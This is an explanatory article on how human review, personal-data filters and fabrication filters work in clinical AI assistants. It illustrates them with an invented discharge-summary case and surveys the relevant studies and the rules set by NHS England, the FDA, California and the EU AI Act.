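# Human review, personal-data blocking and fabrication blocking in clinical AI assistants

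## The three safeguards and where they act

Clinical assistants are programs built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, that draft, summarise, answer questions or take actions in patient care. Hospitals use them mostly to cut paperwork. The programs sometimes state things that nobody recorded, leave out things that matter, or show one person's details to another, so hospitals, clinics and regulators use three safeguards. In human review, a qualified person checks the output and can change or reject it. A personal-data filter looks for personally identifiable information (PII), meaning data that identify a person alone or in combination, and blocks or hides it. A fabrication filter looks for statements that the source material does not support, which many papers call hallucinations.

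### The kinds of assistant

Note-taking assistants, or ambient scribes, listen to a consultation and turn the speech into a transcript and then a note. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, they may also write referral letters, assign clinical codes, fill in parts of the health record and suggest next steps such as a referral. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, tells hospitals to make sure users approve the output before anything further happens.

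Other assistants work from the existing record. A chart-summary tool condenses years of notes before a visit, or turns the notes from a hospital stay into a discharge summary. A question-answering tool looks for a particular fact, such as whether the patient has recently had chemotherapy. One product often does both. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built into its electronic health record. Staff opened about 23,000 sessions in the first three months after launch. Summaries made up about 30% of the queries, and searches for particular facts nearly 28%.

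Patient-messaging assistants draft replies to patients' questions for a clinician to edit and send. Prescription-renewal assistants handle requests for more of a drug the patient already takes. If the clinic allows it, a renewal assistant may produce a prescription rather than a draft, which leaves much less opportunity for someone to catch a mistake afterwards.

### How the text comes about

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model doesn't look anything up during this process, so its only information about a particular patient is in the prompt, the text the software gives it. The prompt contains standing instructions, the user's request and records the software has fetched. In ChatEHR, the user chooses the types of data and the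 time range. The platform then assembles the record, picks a model with enough room for it, and splits the record into chunks if it is still too long.

A summary tool cannot include facts that are missing from its prompt. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians who tried a summary tool in 2024. It ran on a 2023 model limited to 8,192 tokens of input and output combined, and one physician complained that only two notes fitted. The physicians also reported that summaries left out facts that were in the notes the tool had summarised. Current models can take in far more text, but that does not by itself prevent these omissions.

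The same loop can also cause the opposite error, fabrication. A model can write a sentence because similar sentences usually follow such text, whether or not it is true of this patient. Developers can lower the "temperature", a setting for how much randomness goes into each pick. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026) notes that developers often choose a low setting where facts matter. This makes the output more predictable, but it does not prevent a fabrication that is the most probable continuation.

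### A discharge summary with three errors

Mrs Pritchard, an invented patient aged 78, takes 5 mg a day of warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, for an irregular heartbeat. She comes into hospital with a chest infection and gets doxycycline, an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin that can strengthen the effect of warfarin. On the third day a blood test shows her blood clotting too slowly, and the ward doctor cuts her warfarin dose to 3 mg a day. When she is ready to go home, an assistant drafts a discharge summary for her general practitioner (GP) with three errors.

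1. It says that she is allergic to penicillin. Her record has no such entry. (Doctors often give doxycycline to people who cannot take penicillin, so the two tend to appear together in medical text, which may be all the explanation there is.)
2. It says that she "continues warfarin" and leaves out the cut to 3 mg. Her GP's own list still shows 5 mg.
3. It gives a phone number for her next of kin that belongs to another patient on the ward.

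The second error could make her bleed, while the first does its damage slowly. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients with a penicillin label more often get broader or more toxic antibiotics, catch more *Clostridioides difficile* infections and stay in hospital longer. This harm goes unnoticed because the patient just gets a different drug.

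When the doctor presses a button, the software fetches notes, subject to an access rule. The Japanese guide, which covers products that do not count as medical devices under Japanese law, recommends limiting the search to records that the user has permission to see. That rule is too loose here because the doctor is treating both patients and may open both charts. Only a rule that limits the search to Mrs Pritchard's chart for this task keeps the other patient's number out, and even that rule fails if a nurse filed the other patient's note in that chart.

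Next, an input filter scans the prompt before the model receives it. The guide describes software that replaces names, dates of birth, phone numbers and addresses with placeholders, then restores the real values at the end where the product needs them. The filter will probably find the phone number, but if the software restores every placeholder, the stranger's number will come back along with Mrs Pritchard's name. The filter can also mask too much. The guide notes that medication names and test results often count as sensitive personal information in Japan, and a filter that hid the word "warfarin" would leave the model with nothing to write about.

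Two output filters check the model's draft. The personal-data filter cannot block every identifier, because a discharge letter needs some. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Summary (AI Assisted DSUM) FDP product privacy notice*, which covers a tool of this kind in English hospitals, lists the patient's name, address, date of birth and NHS number among the data processed. The filter therefore has to determine whose details it has found, for instance by comparing them with the contacts on file for the patient.

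The fabrication filter compares the draft with the notes. It has a good chance of catching the allergy, which the notes don't support. It will pass "continues warfarin", which is true. It will also pass the phone number if the misfiled note was among the sources, since that note supports it. It can't catch the missing dose change because the draft has no sentence about it to check. Finding that omission would require checking whether facts in the notes appear in the draft, and some way of deciding which of several hundred facts a GP needs.

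The doctor reads last, and could in principle catch all three.

| Safeguard | Invented allergy | Missing dose change | Wrong phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rule | No | No | Yes, unless someone misfiled it in her chart |
| Input filter | No | No | Yes, unless the software restores it later |
| Output filter for personal data | No | No | Yes, if it can tell whose number it is |
| Output filter for fabrication | Probably | No | Only if the number is absent from the sources |
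| Clinician | If she checks the allergy list | If she remembers it or looks it up | If she compares it with the contacts on file |

The doctor is therefore the only safeguard for the dose change. One English hospital has dealt with this by limiting what the model may write. NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026) records a demonstration of the discharge tool by a team from Chelsea and Westminster Hospital. The model drafts most of the narrative, but clinicians themselves write the account of medication changes, what they told the patient, and the advice on what to do if the patient gets worse. A tired doctor can still forget a dose change, but she sees an empty box rather than a fluent paragraph that seems complete.

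Omissions of this sort are common. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot on a 24-bed unit, in which physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. The one draft that a physician thought likely to cause moderate harm reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the treatment course was already complete and that the tablets were meant to prevent something else. Independent reviewers later judged that this draft posed no risk. In the older study by Kahl and colleagues, 46 comments concerned missing information and 5 concerned hallucinations.

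Those counts cover only what doctors noticed. Shah and colleagues instead checked the claims in 719 ChatEHR summaries against the patients' records. They found an average of 0.73 hallucinations per summary, meaning claims the record didn't support, and 1.60 inaccuracies, meaning claims the record contradicted. Both are fabrications in the sense that they lack support. The tools and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between 2 drafts in 100 and 0.73 hallucinations per summary suggests that the count depends a good deal on who checks and how. Checking the claims in a summary also cannot reveal what the summary omits.

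### What a safeguard can do when it finds something

Filter products differ in what they do after detecting a problem. *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines two actions for a widely used set of filters sold by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Blocking replaces the content with a fixed message, while masking replaces only the sensitive part with a tag such as {NAME}. AWS offers masking only for personal data, which makes sense because a letter can do without a phone number, but a GP who reads "allergic to {DRUG}" is worse off than before.

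A filter can also flag text, which leaves it in place but marks it for the reader. It can trigger a rewrite, in which software deletes the passage or asks the model to try again. Or it can send the output to a person and hold it until they decide. Some products can also record a match without intervening. Redpanda's *Guardrail Policy Reference*, a software vendor's manual, describes this option, which lets a hospital watch a filter for a few weeks before allowing it to change or block output.

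For Mrs Pritchard, masking suits the phone number, because blocking the whole summary would force the doctor to write it from scratch. The allergy is harder to handle. The filter has found only that the notes do not support the statement, and a patient can have an allergy that no one wrote down. Flagging the line instead of deleting it lets someone ask her about the allergy.

Rewriting needs particular care because the second version comes from the same kind of process as the first. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by editing a model's draft directly and sometimes by telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort but introduced errors. Those doctors were reading the results, whereas nothing checks an automatic rewrite unless the new text goes through the filters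 again or to a clinician.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and predictive value

Three numbers describe how well any of these checks works. Suppose that a fabrication filter reads 100 summaries, of which 10 contain a fabrication.

| | Filter stops it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 summaries with a fabrication | 8 | 2 |
| 90 summaries without one | 9 | 81 |

Sensitivity is the share of bad items that the filter stops, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The 2 that get through are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of good items that it stops, here 9 out of 90, or 10%, and those 9 are false blocks. Predictive value answers the question that a doctor facing an alert would ask: how likely is it that something is wrong? The filter stopped 17 summaries and was right about 8, so the answer is 47%. (Some writers use "false-alarm rate" for the share of alerts that are wrong, which would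 be 53% here, so it pays to check the denominator.)

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are properties of the filter, at least while the kind of text stays the same, but predictive value also depends on how common the problem is. When a better model fabricates less often, each alert from an unchanged filter is therefore less likely to be right. If the same filter checks 1,000 summaries with the same 10 fabrications among them, it still stops 8 of the fabrications, but it now also stops 99 of the 990 good summaries. Only 8 of the 107 alerts are right, about 7%.

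Elkhalifa and colleagues note that studies repeatedly find that hospital prescribers override more than 90% of drug-allergy alerts, and that most of those overrides are judged appropriate. Overriding a single alert is usually reasonable, but the habit also leads prescribers to dismiss correct warnings.

A filter's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per statement or per summary. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of good statements, and a summary has 20 statements, all of them good, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. A supplier may quote the rate per statement, but a hospital using whole summaries will see a much higher one.

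### Why one cannot stand in for another

The safeguards test different things, so strengthening one does not make up for weakness in another. A personal-data filter protects privacy, but a summary with every identifier removed can still be entirely wrong. A fabrication filter checks whether a source supports a statement, so it can pass errors that are already in the source. If a clerk had mistakenly entered a penicillin allergy in Mrs Pritchard's record thirty years ago, the filter would pass the statement as fully supported. About one hospital patient in ten has a penicillin allergy label, and Elkhalifa and colleagues report that fewer than one in ten of those labels reflects a real, clinically significant allergy.

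The clinician judges whether a supported statement is also true, current and relevant to the GP, and is accountable for the letter. In the English discharge programme, clinicians review, edit and finalise the content before it goes out, and they remain fully responsible for it. A filter cannot take over this role at any sensitivity setting.

The clinician cannot replace the filters either. If the software sends a patient's details to an outside company without permission, the breach has happened before the clinician sees the draft. Clinicians also can't tell that a phone number is wrong just by looking at it. At the April meeting, a member from the Office of the National Data Guardian, which watches over the use of health data in England, warned that clinicians may scrutinise drafts less as they get used to the tool. The programme team accepted that this was a known risk. NHS England records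 that the team plans to audit samples over time and to add controls where review times or editing patterns suggest that people are signing without reading.

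## What laws and regulators require of human review

Almost every rule on clinical AI requires a person to be involved, but the rules differ on who must act and what they must do. "Human oversight" covers at least four separate duties.

| Duty | Who carries it | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before use | The clinician | Read the output and correct it before anyone relies on it | NHS England's guidance on scribes |
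| A checkable basis | The software maker | Show the clinician enough to judge a recommendation independently | The fourth US criterion for unregulated decision support |
| Preserved judgment | The hospital or clinic | Leave the professional able to disagree with the software | California's AB 1979 |
| Means to intervene | The maker, then the hospital | Provide ways to understand, override and stop the system | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act |

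A doctor who signs an AI-written note without reading it breaches a duty to review outputs before use. The other three duties may still have been met: the software may have shown its sources, the hospital may have left her free to disagree, and the screen may have had a working button for rejecting the draft. Of the four, only the duty to review before use would have required Mrs Pritchard's doctor to read the summary that left out her new warfarin dose.

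### Review before use

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* states this duty most plainly. Users must check an AI scribe's notes every time and correct any inaccuracy before the text enters the patient's record, and they are accountable for what goes in. If the scribe has also translated the consultation, someone who understands the other language may need to check the translation.

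NHS England wants the check to happen "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", but doesn't specify how long that is. The phrase could mean that the doctor should check while they still remember the conversation, or that they should have enough time to read properly. A GP who clears thirty notes at seven in the evening may not meet either condition. The employer should make sure that users know about the checking rule and follow it, through policies, training and audits where needed.

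Once the clinician has signed off the summary, the organisation may delete the recording and the transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects privacy, but if the clinician approved a summary that leaves out a symptom, nobody can later compare it with what the patient said.

This is guidance rather than a statute, and it mixes legal requirements with good practice. The legal requirements are based on the accuracy principle in UK data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data correct and up to date. On 31 March 2026, NHS England stopped updating the website that carries the guidance.

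Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review all records created with it according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The statute leaves the depth of the review to the board's standards.

Inside Privacy's *California Enacts Health AI Bill and Protections for Neural Data* describes AB 3030, a 2024 California law on messages to patients about clinical matters. A clinic that uses generative AI to write such a message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, so patients may not learn that AI drafted a reviewed message.

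Insurers face a stricter rule under SB 1120, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day as the law on patient messages, according to Pluribus News' *Calif. sets guardrails for AI in health care*. A physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, not software, must make any decision to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Software may still approve a request by itself. That makes sense for insurance, where the patient's main fear is a wrongful refusal, but it would work badly for prescribing, where a wrongly approved drug can also do harm.

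The laws that come closest to banning AI outright apply to psychotherapy. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and supplementary work, but forbids them from using it to make therapeutic decisions independently or to hold therapeutic conversations with clients. A therapist must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Nevada passed a law the same year that prohibits offering AI as a provider of mental health care.

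California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, he thought the bill's definitions were so broad that they would harm legitimate clinical tools not intended to replace therapy.

### A basis that the clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can be a device. Since 2016 a federal statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, has excluded some of the software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in which the agency explains how it reads the exclusion, lists four criteria. The software must meet all of them:

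1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
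4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

These criteria determine whether software is regulated as a device, and they place no requirements on doctors. Software that fails the fourth criterion can still be sold lawfully, but it counts as a device, and its maker may first need FDA clearance or approval. Software can meet the criteria even if the doctor using it never opens the explanation. The guidance is also non-binding, so a maker may satisfy the statute in another way.

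For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that makers state what the product is for, who should use it and on which patients, and what medical information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results, so that clinicians can tell whether the test population resembles their own patients. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or corrupted data. FDA now also emphasizes usability, recommending that the information most relevant to the decision come first, with further detail available on request.

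One of the agency's examples is a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the guideline it follows, shows how the patient's data match the guideline's conditions for each treatment, and reports whether any expected information was missing from the record. A kidney specialist could review each step of that reasoning.

A language model is harder to fit into this scheme because the rationale it gives may not describe how it produced the answer. Links to the relevant lab result and guideline page are more useful, because they let the clinician judge the recommendation without knowing how the model reached it. The guidance leaves room for this, since it accepts alternative approaches that allow independent review. But a link helps only if the clinician opens it and the linked passage supports the claim.

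#### Time-critical decisions and automation bias

Under the FDA's reading, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency cites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite conflicting evidence. This can lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. The FDA holds that the bias is stronger in urgent situations, when people have less time to consider other information.

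For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. The agency also does not intend to enforce the rules against a tool that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into a care pathway, but it makes no such exception for a tool that does this for acute back pain after an injury.

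In the January text, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the agency moved its reference to automation bias to the fourth criterion and split its analysis of time-critical software between the third and fourth. An article in the National Law Review identified at least one leftover passage that still treats such software as failing the third criterion, possibly by oversight. The outcome for manufacturers is much the same, because a product that fails either criterion is a device.

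#### Single recommendations

The third criterion covers software that supports a professional's judgment. The FDA holds that software goes beyond support when it issues a specific directive, so a ranked list of treatments meets the criterion but a single instruction does not. The 2026 guidance keeps that reading, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

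The National Law Review points out that it is unclear how the FDA will decide when only one option is appropriate. The agency's own examples include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors can often choose among several antibiotics for an infection, as they could for Mrs Pritchard's chest infection, so if this program qualifies, the condition is less strict than it sounds. A single recommendation also gives the clinician no alternatives on the screen to compare it with, so the clinician has to rely more on the explanation that the fourth criterion calls for.

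#### Note-taking tools and tools for patients

The FDA's position on summaries and scribes is uncertain. The agency lists patient data reports and summaries, including discharge papers, among the functions that can meet the third criterion. It has also signalled in the past that clinical documentation software is administrative support, which does not need to meet the criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's view of the full range of documentation tools is still unclear. The uncertainty matters most for products that do more than record, such as a scribe that writes the note and then proposes a referral.

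The exclusion covers only software for health care professionals. A program that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device. The guidance has no counterpart to the fourth criterion for these users, so it does not explain what a patient without medical training would need to see to judge a recommendation. The FDA instead refers makers to its older policies on mobile apps, wellness products and other software, and promises further examples. Under some of those policies, it chooses not to enforce its requirements. The maker of a symptom chatbot can therefore tell that the product is probably a device, but not whether the FDA will enforce the requirements for it.

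The FDA issued the revision on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without asking for public comment. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI.

### Preserved judgment: California's AB 1979

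US states license doctors and nurses, while the FDA regulates products. In California, Assembly Member Mia Bonta wrote AB 1979, and the California Nurses Association sponsored it. California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) summarises an early version, dated 19 March, that would have prohibited hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment. Read literally, that would have covered a program that warns a doctor about a dangerous drug combination.

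By 9 April, the ban had narrowed to tasks that replace professional judgment, according to California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). By 23 April, the bill centred on a review duty. According to California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), it required providers to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of a decision-support system, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving any decision based on that output.

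The final act also omits that duty. Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the 2 July text, which contains the wording that became law. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) is a bill tracker's copy of the act, which Newsom signed on 30 September. From 1 January 2027, the act requires providers to take "reasonable steps" so that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a decision-support system informs care.

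The signed law is considerably weaker than the April text. A provider now has to make a reasonable effort rather than secure a result. The professional no longer has to exercise judgment on each decision that draws on the software, only to remain able to. The law also drops the explicit step of reviewing and approving, and the rule against relying solely on the output. If a hospital trains its staff, tells them they may overrule the software and gives them time to do so, but one of its doctors accepts every recommendation for a month without thinking, the hospital probably has a good defence under the signed law. It would have been in breach of the April text.

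Summaries of the law tend to overstate what it requires. The statute protects a professional's ability to exercise independent judgment, but Holland & Knight writes, under the heading "The Clinician Makes the Final Call", that providers must take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional "exercises" that judgment.

California's law also sets two prohibitions that are firmer than this duty. A provider may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function legally reserved for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language report that draws on the Mercury News, gives prescribing and ordering tests as examples. A California clinic could therefore let an assistant prepare a prescription renewal but not issue one by itself. Utah has waived some of its rules to let assistants issue renewals themselves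 in pilots.

The law is least clear about documentation. The act exempts "automated decision systems" that providers use for documentation and communication without professional judgment, such as reminders or notices that a record has changed. It defines those systems as ones that issue simplified output, such as a score or classification, so a four-paragraph discharge summary may not fit. The summary may also involve professional judgment, because someone has to decide which facts the GP needs. Without the exemption, the duty to preserve judgment covers the summary if it counts as an "evaluation, or analysis" that aids decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

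According to World Journal, spokespeople for Bonta and for the nurses' association gave no examples of current uses that the law forbids. The Medical Board of California or its osteopathic counterpart will handle violations by physicians, and licensing boards may seek a court order if a violation amounts to practising without a licence.

A companion law, SB 503, takes effect on the same day. As Holland & Knight explains, it requires providers to monitor decision-support systems for biased effects on groups of patients and to reduce those effects. Reviewing outputs one at a time can't meet this requirement. For example, a doctor who sees a cautious recommendation for one patient can't tell whether the software is more cautious with women than with men.

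### Liability when a clinician fails to override

AB 2575, a second bill that the nurses' association sponsored, dealt with lawsuits over bad recommendations that clinicians had accepted. A defendant in an injury case can argue that someone else's later act was a "superseding cause", which broke the link between the defendant's fault and the harm. For example, a software company might admit that its product recommended the wrong dose but argue that the doctor should have overridden it.

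GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the version of the bill that passed both houses on 31 August. The bill would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the decision-support system from using that defence. Defendants could still have presented evidence about other people's share of the fault, or about their own precautions, such as clear warnings of the product's limits. The bar would not have applied to malpractice suits against the licensed clinicians who gave the care.

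The bill would also have forbidden employers to punish a worker solely for overriding the software or for relying on it. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, and an employer could have shown that it acted for another reason. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* omits these limits when it describes the provision as a ban on adverse action against the worker "even when a patient is harmed".

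The 18 June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have let staff ask for a list of every decision-support system in use, with a summary of each one's intended use, known risks, validation and performance. This would have helped clinicians judge the software, but legislators removed those provisions before the final vote.

Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September, the day he signed AB 1979. Holland & Knight report that he found the bill's "solely based on" standard impractical and objected that the state's labor commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. Both reasons concern the part about employment, but the veto also blocked the part about liability. Developers and hospitals in California can therefore still argue that the clinician's failure to override the AI was a superseding cause.

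They may well lose that argument. Courts generally ask whether the later failure was foreseeable, and FDA guidance describes over-reliance on software as a known human tendency. Existing California law already stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but a company can still try to blame the clinician who trusted the software. For a hospital deciding how much to rely on human review, this means that the reviewer can serve as a legal defense as well as a safety check, and a signature on every output may help in court even if nobody had time to read the outputs.

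### Means to intervene: Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law also requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Much software that supports diagnosis or treatment meets both conditions. A scribe that only transcribes and formats speech is usually not a medical device, and so not high-risk. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk.

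Article 14 requires makers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the maker could foresee. The measures must suit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The maker either builds them in or specifies them for the hospital to put in place. They have to enable the person in charge of oversight to:

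- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and must support them.

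Article 14 does not require a doctor to approve each output. It requires a similar check only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, where two competent people must in most cases separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. For medical software, it requires that people be able to intervene. A hospital could comply while its doctors accept nearly every suggestion, provided that they understand the system, know about automation bias and can reject what it proposes.

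The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. It postponed the duties for the emergency triage systems on the Act's separate list to 2 December 2027. Until the duties apply, the existing device regulations remain in force. They require makers to reduce the risk of errors in use but contain no article on human oversight.

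A further change could stop Article 14 from applying directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations that would move them to another part of the AI Act's list of product laws, where most of the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission would instead have to take those requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the device regulations. If Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal as it stands, the duty to enable oversight would apply to a hospital's diagnostic software only through such rules, whose content and timing are undecided. Otherwise, Article 14 will apply directly from August 2028.

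### The case for mandatory review and the case against it

Supporters of the California bills point to what they say is happening at work. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, president of the California Nurses Association, told reporters that employers are bringing AI into work that nurses and doctors should do. In July another union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, complained to state and federal authorities about Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital and insurance group. According to World Journal, the union alleges that an algorithm assessed people seeking mental health care and recommended a level of care without oversight by a licensed clinician. Kaiser did not respond to questions about the complaint, but its spokesperson said that clinicians make the care decisions and AI assists them.

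For the unions, a review duty protects patients as well as the reviewers' jobs and standing. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* describes the bills as protecting patients, defending nurses' professional judgment and holding corporations accountable. The unions' interest in the outcome does not make the safety argument wrong, but it helps to explain why the bills concentrate on who decides rather than on how often the decisions are right.

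In a statement that the Medical Board of California reproduces, Bonta argues for caution by citing a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a deliberately biased AI model. She adds that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The drop is a strong reason to keep bad models out of hospitals but a weaker reason to require review, because the clinicians in the study were the reviewers, and they did worse with the model than without it.

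The bill's opponents mostly accepted that clinicians should decide, but they thought the bill was too broad. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies thought the definition of AI could cover tools that are already regulated and widely used. The Medical Board's August list of opponents included Epic, a major supplier of electronic health records. Kaiser and the California Hospital Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

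In California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition opposing the bill argued that providers do not use AI to make care decisions. The coalition said the software assists providers, makes better use of resources and reduces burnout. Review affects that last benefit because every minute a doctor spends checking a draft reduces the time the draft saved. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) also lists benefits of AI, which are help with searching the medical literature, earlier diagnosis, less paperwork and better access to care in remote areas.

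There is some tension in the hospitals' position, because if AI never makes care decisions, a rule that no decision may rest solely on AI would burden them little. A stronger form of their objection is that compliance would be hard to prove. A hospital runs thousands of decisions a day through software that sorts, ranks and warns, and under the April text it might have had to show that a professional had thought independently about any one of them. It could log clicks and reading times, but these don't show what someone was thinking. The signed law avoids that problem by requiring reasonable steps, which a hospital can document.

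Narrowing AB 1979 reduced opposition to it. By the time of the signing, the hospital association and the California Medical Association, which represents 50,000 physicians, were neutral on the bill, according to World Journal. The physicians had opposed earlier versions as a broad ban on AI tools in medicine. A spokesperson for the hospitals said that clinicians should keep the final decision on patient care, which is close to what the nurses had asked for. The hospitals and nurses could agree on this principle because it leaves open how much checking a final decision requires.

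## How clinicians review AI drafts and how many errors they catch

Careful review of an AI draft takes six steps. The clinician notices that a statement needs checking, finds its source, compares the two, judges whether any difference matters for the patient, corrects the draft and signs it. Few people work through these steps one at a time, and a busy doctor may go straight from reading to signing. Separating the steps is still useful because different errors get through at different steps.

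The penicillin allergy that the assistant invented for Mrs Pritchard gets through at the first step of review. The line is short and plausible, and it appears where a reader expects to see allergies, so a doctor who doesn't know the patient's history has no reason to check it. A doctor who does check can easily open the allergy list, find no penicillin on it and delete the line.

The omitted warfarin dose reduction gets through at the same step, because the draft has no sentence about it for the doctor to check. Checking "continues warfarin" against the record might even reassure her, because the record shows that the patient is still taking it. Unless she remembers the dose change, she has to start from the record and look for each important fact in the draft. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking drafts against the record rather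 than reading them for plausibility.

Some errors change how definite a statement sounds. Suppose a ward doctor suggested moving Mrs Pritchard from warfarin to apixaban, a newer drug that needs fewer blood tests, and she said she would think about it. The draft reads "will switch to apixaban". Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that AI scribes could turn a tentative discussion into a definite action. The reviewer may well check the sentence against its source and still miss the error, because both mention the same drug. Or the reviewer may notice the difference but dismiss it as a matter of wording. Mrs Pritchard's GP, who was not there, would have no way to tell what she had agreed to.

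The source for an AI scribe's note is a conversation, so a doctor who checks the note at the end of the day may be relying on memory after several similar consultations. Preston and colleagues, who work on safety and human factors, point out that checking during the consultation would defeat the purpose of the scribe, which is to let the doctor attend to the patient.

### Catch rates in two simulations

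Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires knowing which errors the drafts contained. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) audited the AI drafts used in a simulation at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, took an hour's break, and then edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. The audit found one fabrication in the 50 drafts, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

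That is a good result, but it covers only six people and one error. The six had also written up the same patient by hand shortly before, which made it easier to remember that there was no splint. A doctor who starts from the AI draft doesn't have that advantage.

The audit also found six omissions. Song and colleagues found that the same items were missing from 21 of the physicians' 36 handwritten notes, and they infer that the items were of low importance. That may be right, although doctors also forget important things. The audit did not compare the omissions with the edited notes, so it gives no catch rate for omissions.

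Biro and colleagues (2025) found much weaker review when they tested replies to patients' messages. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). All but one physician "sent" at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. Epocrates reports that, depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct it adequately, and that physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

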